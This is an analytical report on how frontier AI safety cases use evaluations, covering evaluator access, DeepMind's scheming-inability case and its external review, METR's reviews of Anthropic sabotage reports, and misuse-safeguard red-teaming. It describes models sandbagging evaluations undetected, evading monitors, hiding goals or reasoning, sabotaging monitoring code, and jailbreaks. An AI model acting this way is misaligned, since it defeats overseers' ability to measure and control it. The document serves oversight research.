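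Deadlines and voluntary access also limit what an institute can do. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on similar models that are available earlier, but it had no settled way to define "similar". Publication also requires negotiation. UK AISI wanted to share enough for others to trust its results without revealing its full methods, and it wanted guarantees that companies would not log its test questions. A published summary may omit details because of an agreement with the company, and readers should be told when it does.

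### Independent evaluators, their pay and their access

Non-profits and consultancies could in theory combine independence with specialist skill, but companies control their access to models. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to NPR, SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, says outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Short tests are a particular problem for inability arguments, which depend on failed attempts.

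Limited access causes similar problems. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that evaluators need access to model weights and infrastructure. It cites METR's preliminary evaluation of o3, in which METR said that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited information about the model.

Evaluators who get more access to a company can also have closer ties to it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has an arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to other companies. NPR found that the two firms' press releases didn't address the possible conflict of interest.

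METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it receives free use of their products and access to unreleased models. It admits that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

Evaluators can reasonably defend their ties to the companies. Robin Bloomfield, one of the developers of Assurance 2.0, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people who have it will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Banning every connection would leave few competent evaluators, since the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Disclosure helps, as do rules like those of SecureBio, which publishes its own report alongside the company's where publication is appropriate, and corrects its errors publicly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent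 Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, which would weaken the link between a particular company and the evaluator it pays but would not fix the short deadlines.

A conflict of interest is best treated as a defeater that a reviewer can investigate. It could have affected which tasks the testers chose, when they stopped trying to improve the score, or how they worded the conclusion. A plan registered in advance limits the influence on the choice of tasks. Complete logs let someone else judge whether the testers stopped too early, and the right to publish without the company's approval protects the wording.

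### Secret evidence

Some test details should stay secret. A detailed set of questions about bioweapons could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on any public test. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that hides its test data to prevent such training, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports. Companies may also withhold their elicitation methods because competitors could copy them. Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency, with "selective disclosure" to protect items such as hazardous datasets and jailbreak methods. A report should give its reason for withholding each item, because commercial secrets deserve less protection than information that could help someone build a weapon.

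Redacted summaries are the simplest solution. McCaslin and colleagues give a model example in which the developer blacks out the name of a pathogen and every technical step in an answer. A reader can still see that the question requires a detailed protocol and is about average in difficulty for the test.

When a summary would reveal too much or explain too little, the developer can show the full evidence to a trusted reviewer, such as a government institute, which makes a public statement about it. STREAM accepts such statements in place of sensitive details. The safety case then cites the statement instead of the test report, and its argument must also include side-claims that the reviewer was competent, saw everything relevant and was free to disagree in public.

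The wording of the reviewer's statement therefore matters. "The company shared its results with us" supports almost nothing. If the reviewer instead wrote that it picked 200 failed runs at random, read them all and found two in which better tools might have led to success, that would be useful evidence about elicitation, even for readers who never see the runs.

**Controlled access** suits classified evidence, which people with security clearance can examine in a secure setting. Even the developer may not be allowed to see classified evidence for its own safety case. In 2024, UK AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings that involve national security. The institute could answer a narrow question, such as whether the developer's list of risk models omits a route to harm that the government takes seriously. A "yes" would be a defeater even if the institute couldn't describe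 the route, while a "no" would support the side-claim that the list is complete.

*Evaluation Cards* also mentions cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a document that change if anyone edits it. A developer could publish the hash of a secret test plan before testing and show the plan after testing to a reviewer, who could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the threshold. This doesn't prove that the threshold was sensible. A developer could also register several plans and reveal only the most convenient one, so it should have to disclose how many it registered.

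### What law and policy ask for

Few of the rules that exist by late 2026 require the kind of evidence a safety case needs. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies that sign the Code commit to using outside evaluators, with exceptions such as the one for similarly safe models. NAAIMES notes that the Code also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is not an artefact of the test), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. NPR describes outside evaluation under the AI Act as recommended, not required.

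The European Commission has its own powers to obtain access to models for evaluation. In April 2026 comments on those powers, the Future of Life Institute welcomed provisions for every level of access that a company gives its own employees. Such access would remove much of an outside evaluator's disadvantage.

Under California's SB 53, passed in 2025, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have powers to verify the claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) sum up this approach in the title of their paper, *Trust but Verify*. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). How much detail California will demand is still open, and Singer and colleagues write that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. A disclosure law can give reviewers more information without guaranteeing that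 it includes the number of runs or the computing budget.

In the White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA made voluntary pledges, including one to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. A company could keep that pledge by having an auditor check its procedures without testing a model, which would produce no capability evidence. NPR reported at the time that no law required third-party evaluations.

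Australia's government proposed going further on 10 November 2026, when it announced that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law, start date or definition of which companies it would cover. The government also has not said what an evaluation would involve or how evaluators would get access to confidential models. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee discussed independent verification and evidence before release in *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, but the report has no legal force.

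### The evidence package

Someone who wants to reuse a result needs more than these rules guarantee. The package below combines the reporting standards with the requirements of a safety case, and separates what a tester can usually publish from what a trusted reviewer should see.

| Part | Publish | Show to a trusted reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | The risk model, the scores that would count for and against the claim, and the date the testers chose them | The full test plan, and any other plans the testers registered |
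| System | Exact version, provider, tools, safeguards, and differences from the released system | Access to the tested version, or proof of which version it was |
| Tasks | Number, origin, method of selection and a representative example, redacted if necessary | All tasks and correct answers, and checks for leaks into training data |
| Elicitation | Types of prompts and tools, computing budget per attempt, any fine-tuning, and why the testers stopped | Prompts, code, and every setting tried and rejected |
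| Runs | Attempts and successes for each task, including unreported tests of earlier versions | Complete logs, labelled by purpose |
| Failures | Numbers of refusals, crashes, cheating attempts and faulty tasks, and the score under each way of counting them | The records of failed runs, with the reviewer free to choose a sample |
| Grading | Who or what graded the answers, and how often graders agreed | Marking instructions and disputed answers |
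| Baselines | Who took part, how long they had, what tools they used and how they scored on the same version of the test | Anonymous individual results |
| Deviations and uncertainty | Every change from the plan or the usual method, intervals, and how the testers calculated them | The analysis code and data |
| Testers | Time, access, funding, conflicts of interest, and who could change or block the report | Contracts, and the comments the company made on drafts |
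| Withheld evidence | What is missing, why, who has seen it and what they concluded | The withheld material |
| Validity | The date, and the changes that would require a new test | Later versions, tools and incidents that might count as such changes |

A reviewer could use the package to recalculate the intervals, apply a different threshold or check whether the tested system resembles the one in the safety case. For a test of a safeguard or a model's propensities, the package would also need details such as the attacks testers tried or the situations in which they observed the model.

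Small evaluators may not be able to do all of this, and NAAIMES says it is an open question which items they should prioritise. France's AI evaluation institute advises them to begin by asking which results would change a decision. After that, the best choices seem to be the exact model version, the computing budget and the raw counts of attempts and successes, because these take almost no effort to record during a test and later readers often cannot reconstruct them.

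## What did outside reviewers find in a safety case built on evaluations?

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The case deals with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and nearly all of its evidence comes from evaluations. Six outside reviewers criticized the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026. METR has reviewed similar reports by Anthropic. Both groups accepted many of the test results but disputed what the developers inferred from them.

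### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind wanted to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm when its own staff used it, even if the model had harmful goals. This avoids the harder job of proving that the model's goals are good. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a model with harmful goals needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it).
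2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, it cited expert consensus.

The evidence for the second step came from 5 stealth tests and 11 situational-awareness tests. The stealth tests included covering up a forbidden action, getting forbidden content past a monitor, and influencing a person's decision unnoticed. In most of the awareness tests, the model could complete its task only by noticing and removing an obstacle on the computer it was using.

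Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at covering its tracks and evading the monitor, and didn't reliably pass the awareness tests. The persuasion results were less reassuring, since models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. DeepMind acknowledged weak points, calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and telling readers to take the human baselines "with a pinch of salt". It expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months.

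Because the lack of either skill would be enough, DeepMind has two chances to be right. Suppose a reviewer is 70% confident in the stealth half of the argument and 70% confident in the awareness half. If the halves are independent, the chance that at least one holds is

1 − 0.3² = 91%.

If the same problem would defeat both halves, the chance stays at 70%. Sandbagging is such a problem because it could lower the scores in both sets of tests.

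### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Stephen Barrett, who led the work, had co-written the 2025 study of confidence in the cyber template. Robin Bloomfield co-developed Assurance 2.0, the method the reviewers used. Some of the others had never worked on a safety case.

The outside reviewers worked from published documents and had little contact with DeepMind. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

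Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then drew its own model of the system, worked out ways it could cause harm, looked for reasons to doubt each claim and weighed the test results. It also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case doesn't justify its conclusion. The reviewers set out to show that the AI model was not safe to deploy, to counteract the bias of people defending their own work. This approach is good for finding flaws, but it doesn't produce a balanced estimate of the danger.

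The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, or reasons the safety case might fail, ten of which DeepMind had already acknowledged in its paper. They objected that DeepMind had neither resolved those ten nor estimated the risk they left. DeepMind had said only that it expected the safety case to hold in the near future.

### The verdict on the tests

To weigh a test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In symbols, this is the likelihood ratio

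*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*),

where *E* is the evidence and *C* the claim. As an illustration, take a reader who starts out undecided, at 50%. Evidence with a ratio of 3 raises that to 75%, while evidence with a ratio of 1.3 raises it only to about 57%.

The reviewers didn't publish ratios because they thought the inputs too subjective and the tests too similar to one another. They gave verbal ratings instead:

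| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the skill that matters | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the skill in real use | Weak support | Weak support |

"Weak support" means that the results favour the claim a little. It doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro probably has the skill.

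The awareness tests got lower marks mainly because they resemble one another. In nine of the 11, the model has to realise that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought the set amounted to about three distinct tests, which makes failing them all weaker evidence that a model lacks awareness. If a model failed 11 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its success rate at such tests would be 24%, but with three tests it would be 63%. A model might also fail because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, rather than because it is unaware of its situation.

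Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support. The cover-up test was the most useful because it requires several steps, from spotting an opportunity to removing the traces. Failure in a long strategic game was harder to interpret, since a model that is bad at planning would fail it too. The reviewers counted the remaining two tests, including the one on influencing decisions, as weak evidence against the claim.

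These ratings are the judgement of two team members, and others might have rated the stealth tests differently. The objection to the awareness tests is easier to check, because DeepMind published its evaluations and anyone can see how similar they are.

### What counts as severe harm?

DeepMind's paper doesn't define "severe harm". Elsewhere the company has described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", excluded any harm that happens regularly, and said that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers objected that nobody can check a claim of safety without knowing which harms it covers. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

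DeepMind has a point that a company shouldn't decide alone how much harm society will tolerate. But it could have adopted a provisional threshold, as the reviewers did, and let others challenge it. The definition matters because a computer outage that costs $2 billion is severe under the reviewers' definition and perhaps not under DeepMind's. Some of the reviewers' other objections depend on which definition is right.

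### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and the need for stealth

DeepMind's first step includes the claim that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The diagram of the safety case promises "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. They offered two counter-examples:

- In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.
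- In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

Nobody at either company needed to be stealthy. A single bad change got past the usual checks.

Knight Capital doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition, because it lost less than half of $1 billion. CrowdStrike meets it if the estimate is roughly right.

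DeepMind could also partly defend its argument by noting that both incidents were accidents, while the argument concerns deliberate, secret harm. But a colleague who misses an accidental fault when checking a software change would probably also miss the same fault if someone had planted it. The CrowdStrike incident therefore seems to refute the claim that a model would need the stealth of the *most skilled* humans. A model might still need some stealth, since a saboteur also has to avoid suspicion before and after the change.

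The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid huge unauthorised positions that came to light in 2008. This may be their best example because the trader acted deliberately.

DeepMind could make the weaker claim that oversight *usually* prevents severe harm, but it would have to estimate how often oversight fails and how many chances the model gets. If each harmful change had a 0.1% chance of getting through, a model that tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk would be that high only if overseers also missed the model's hundreds of failed attempts.

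The premise about situational awareness has weaker support than DeepMind suggested. According to the reviewers, the sources DeepMind cited show that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm. One of those sources also describes failures that require no awareness. An employee might also put internal documents in the model's prompt, giving it information it would otherwise have to work out.

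### The model and the system around it

The reviewers couldn't tell exactly which system DeepMind's safety case covered, so they drew their own diagram of it. The diagram had 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors, and the people who assign tasks and approve the results. DeepMind had mainly tested one component, the language model. Its paper also didn't specify whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

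Looking at this wider picture, the reviewers found routes to harm that the tests don't cover. A model that helps write monitoring software could weaken it, and a more capable successor could exploit the weakness months later. An employee could also give a model too much access by mistake. The reviewers described three scenarios involving this kind of mistake and thought that none of them required stealth or situational awareness.

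One scenario began with a badly configured test environment that gave an AI agent privileged access and unrestricted use of the internet. The reviewers rated it moderately plausible. UK AISI's incident three months later makes the start of the scenario easier to believe, though not the severe harm at its end.

The objection about these routes is fair, even though the text of DeepMind's paper repeatedly limits the argument to harm through scheming. The main claim in the paper's diagram is broader, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this wording on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. DeepMind could answer much of the objection by narrowing the claim, but a narrower claim would be less useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

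DeepMind's reliance on oversight also makes it unclear which type of argument it is making. DeepMind presented an inability argument, which should hold even without safeguards. But if the model is safe only because staff would catch anything short of expert stealth, the argument is partly about control, and DeepMind would need evidence that its staff do catch such things. It gave no details of who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in, or how much they can read in a day. The reviewers noticed this confusion on their first reading but said little more about it. It may be the most serious problem they found, because better tests of the model wouldn't fix it.

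### Relying on tests alone

Another counter-case concerns the type of evidence. In established industries, a safety case combines tests with design analysis, operating experience and checks on how the developer works. DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour. The reviewers write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish through outside testing alone. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take about three billion trials without a failure.

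That standard seems too strict for some inability arguments. We can be confident without a billion trials that a pocket calculator can't sabotage a company, because we understand how it works and it is nowhere near having the ability. The objection is stronger when a model is close to the threshold and nobody can explain its failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at least partly in that position, given its results on influencing people.

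The reviewers also wanted assurance about the organisation, and named four ways in which a safety case based only on tests of the model could fail:

- The company updates the model, and the results no longer apply.
- The testing software is faulty, or the model has tampered with it.
- Commercial pressure leads managers to weaken oversight.
- The staff lack the necessary skills, or don't feel free to report problems.

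All four are reasonable concerns for a company about to deploy a model, but it is less clear that a paper about one risk should have to address them. DeepMind may have had controls on updates and staff training that it didn't describe. If so, it could have referred to them and shown the evidence to a trusted reviewer.

### A deployment decision or a research exercise?

How harshly to judge these gaps depends on how DeepMind used the safety case. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that it informed the deployment decision. But a later edition of DeepMind's safety framework calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory, which suggests that the case was research. The reviewers couldn't tell which it was, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision.

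The case was incomplete by that standard, but it did well as research. The reviewers called it unusually explicit about its structure, its dependence on tests and its weaknesses, and said that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. A vaguer argument would have given them much less to criticise, and they worried that their review might discourage other developers from publishing at all.

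Most of the reviewers' main doubts came up when they first read the case. They write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected it early, asked for the missing descriptions of the system and its risks, and saved their effort for a second version.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of future models. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

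METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions, such as that no training had quietly reduced the model's relevant abilities.

Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, which led to a change in the report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning without giving them up. Someone who had only the published report could not have discovered the mistake.

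METR's access was also limited. It had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished, and it couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into the models. Anthropic could check METR's text for confidential information before publication, but made no changes.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low for all nine routes and that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, but it disagreed on three significant points. It thought the model might conceal harmful goals without ever writing them down, and that evaluation awareness might have affected the behaviour tests more than Anthropic allowed for. It also objected that, for two of the routes, Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of the sabotage, so a reader couldn't compare this with the model's ability.

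METR also rejected one of Anthropic's smaller arguments, that the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks was a sign of limited ability. METR replied that being easy to trick is almost no evidence of how well a model can carry out a complex task.

METR objected more strongly to the 2026 report, on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its own staff, which METR doubted would reliably detect a worrying new ability. METR was also uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests.

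During this review, too, METR found problems by asking questions privately. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had methodological faults and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

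METR's agreement also depended on evidence from outside the evaluations. METR (2026) would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is useful, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so no safety case for that decision could have included it. It is also weak evidence about slow sabotage inside an AI company, which might not cause a visible incident for months.

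In a later review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also said that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

| | DeepMind's safety case | Anthropic's 2025 report | Anthropic's 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available to reviewers | Published documents and a clarification of the main claim | Unredacted report, internal data, checklist and one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions |
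| Conclusion | Weak support for the claims about real use | Agreement that the risk is low | Agreement that the risk is very low but not negligible |
| Main doubts | Premises, system description and reliance on tests | Hidden reasoning and evaluation awareness | Evaluation awareness and no good upper limit on ability |

METR's conclusions look much more favorable than those of DeepMind's reviewers, but the two groups were answering different questions. METR asked whether the risk was actually low, and could draw on private evidence and its own tests of Anthropic's models. DeepMind's reviewers asked whether a published argument justified its conclusion, which an argument can fail to do even if the conclusion is true.

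### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues discuss AI safety cases in general, but their criticism applies closely to DeepMind's safety case. Their basic objection is that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, then leave out most of what those industries do. AI developers who don't adopt those methods can't rely on the reputation safety cases have in those industries.

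The main thing the reviewers find missing is risk management throughout development. An engineer would list the hazards, remove those they could, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk. For biological weapons, a developer might start with the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add further protections for the requests that get through. A safety case would explain each decision.

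Feakins and colleagues also disagree with a suggestion they find in work from UK AISI that arguments about an organisation's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. They think these arguments probably matter more for more capable systems, since a powerful system that nobody fully understands depends more on the people running it. DeepMind's reviewers reached much the same view in their counter-case about the organisation.

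Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative safety case with controls before, during and after deployment, but it is still untested. They support it with published research rather than results from a particular model, and they accept that many of the quantitative methods used in other industries may not work for frontier AI. Their criticism is a good guide to what DeepMind's case lacked, but it doesn't prove that a fuller case would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro safer.

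### Reusing the case at a fictional robot company

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and four others tried to use DeepMind's argument for a different decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use an AI agent to write code for its products and has to decide whether scheming by the agent could lead to harm.

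A customer in this position can't examine the model's training, so it would like to receive a safety case for the model and build its own argument around it. DeepMind's case was the closest available example, and the researchers note that developers don't currently supply such cases to customers.

The borrowed argument needed a lot of work. The researchers withdrew DeepMind's premise about oversight and developed a separate argument for how RobotCorp would oversee the agent's code. They also had to consider code in robots already sold, where switching off the agent would come too late. That left little reason to keep the inability branch, which relied on DeepMind's tests.

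The researchers' larger concern is that managers may approve a safety case they don't understand, especially if AI helped to write it. They want each decision-maker to list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. For example, a RobotCorp manager doesn't need to know how a test works internally if only the result matters. But if the manager doesn't understand why failing the test should predict safe behaviour in a factory, and the decision depends on that, they should find out, rely on someone they have good reason to trust, or not approve the agent.

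The researchers also suggest checks for a case that looks convincing only because its authors left out awkward facts or defined the system too narrowly. The reviewers had found the second problem in DeepMind's case. These proposals are at an early stage. The researchers designed questions to test a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has yet tried to answer them.

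## What can evaluations support once a model has the dangerous capability?

An inability argument fails once the developer can no longer rule out the dangerous capability, even if nobody has yet shown that the model has it. OpenAI reached that point with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal tests showed such large gains in programming and cyber security that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, the higher of the two cyber levels in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the evidence as preliminary but gives it as one reason for stronger monitoring and containment during training. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical and released the model two days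 later.

For about three weeks, OpenAI could not establish whether Astra had reached the Critical level, so the inability argument had already failed in early August.

### OpenAI's evidence on Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

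OpenAI began with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws, and Astra scored 100%. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

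Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra combined several flaws so that opening a web page let it run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

The expert tests are the best evidence because they involved real, protected software. They don't quite match the definition, though, which refers to "many" critical systems and excludes human help. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system, and doesn't explain how much the experts guided the model. A claim that Astra lacks the capability would be weak if its evidence had gaps like these. The gaps matter less for a claim that Astra has it, because overestimating the model would lead to unnecessary safeguards rather than the unsafe release that could follow from underestimating it.

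### Where inability claims survive

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its level for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its level for novel ones. It still uses the inability argument for novel weapons but can no longer use it for known ones, so a safety case for Opus 5.5 would have to rely on safeguards for known weapons.

The remaining claim is also harder to test, because there are no solved examples of a novel weapon to use for fine-tuning. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a revised threshold for novel weapons among the company's policy changes, so anyone who cites "below CB-2" needs to say which version they mean.

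The same report includes an inability claim in its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Anthropic claims that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". This is only one of eight claims, and others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether the company's protections would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that these abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

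OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI doesn't claim that Astra does this unprompted. The finding doesn't undermine the Critical result, since sandbagging can't produce a false success. But it weakens claims that Astra lacks other dangerous capabilities, because the monitors might not notice if the model were hiding one.

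### New uses for capability results

According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer whose model has a dangerous capability needs explicit measures against misuse and a control case to show that the measures work.

Capability results help determine which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High capability level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In Astra's case, OpenAI had to guard against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions on its own, which it could do inside the company.

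The results also help determine how much harm the safeguards must prevent. If a model gives an attacker hardly any help, a filter that blocks half of their requests may be enough. The same filter would be nearly useless if the answers it let through gave the attacker everything they needed. Finally, the developer can combine the capability results with safeguard tests to estimate the risk that remains.

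### The safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could make that estimate. UK AISI, which employed three of the six authors, presented the work in June 2025. Its example is a hypothetical AI assistant that people can use only through the developer's servers. Capability tests have already shown that, without safeguards, the assistant would help novices cause large-scale harm. Novices here are people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

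The developer first sets a risk threshold, the maximum expected harm that the assistant may add, measured for example in deaths or financial losses per year. Goemans and colleagues avoided setting such a threshold in their cyber template, but a developer who admits that some risk remains needs one to compare that risk with.

The next step is to test the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm, and a red team tries to get the protected assistant to fulfil them. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. The red team should be more skilled than the novices and have at least the same resources. Its members earn money for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder would gain from a failed attack.

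The test measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, as well as whether red-team members succeed. For each red-team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. Constant account bans would make this test slow and erratic, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban. The developer then adds that time to the first team's results.

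The developer then feeds the results into an **uplift model**. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts to cause harm each year, *D* the damage from a success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of time that people will spend on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds:

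*U* = *R*(protected) − *R*(none).

(The printed formula for a world without the assistant uses the success curve for the *unprotected* assistant, which must be a slip, since it contradicts the paper's own definitions.)

Capability tests and expert judgement supply the success curve for the unprotected assistant. The safeguard test then shifts that curve to the right, because an attacker makes the same progress but takes longer:

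*p*(protected) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unprotected) at time *r*/*Q*.

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant, and *E*(*r*) is the time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices make 100 attempts a year, each attempt lasts four months, and a success causes $100 million of damage. The chance of success rises by the same amount with each month of useful work. The red team spends four hours evading safeguards for every hour of useful help, so an attacker who uses the protected assistant can spend only a fifth of their time on useful work.

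| Situation | Chance of success per month | Expected successes per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.4 | $40 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 4 | $400 million |
| Protected assistant | 0.2% | 0.8 | $80 million |

The unprotected assistant would add $360 million of expected harm a year, and the protected one adds $40 million. If the developer has set the threshold at $50 million, the protected assistant passes.

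Now suppose that the capability tests missed half of what the assistant can do, and the true chance of success with the unprotected assistant is 2% per month. The chance with the protected assistant rises to 0.4% per month, and the expected harm rises to $160 million. The assistant then adds $120 million, more than twice the threshold, although the safeguards and the red team's results are the same. An error in a capability test can therefore invalidate a safeguards case even when the safeguard test was accurate.

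The example also depends on attackers having to keep finding new ways around the safeguards. UK AISI's experts took more than seven hours to find one universal jailbreak. If a jailbreak like that kept working, the search would be a trivial delay in a four-month project. In the case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates the safeguards every day to block newly discovered attacks, so an attacker may have to start again. A safeguard report should therefore give both how long an attack took to find and how long it kept working.

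### Response after release

A red team of a few dozen people can't match everyone who will try to break a released model. Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing after release, and red-team members can look for jailbreaks that other people have published. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

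To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated the worst case, in which somebody releases a universal jailbreak and the safeguards suddenly stop working. In the simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices need time to make progress even with an unprotected model.

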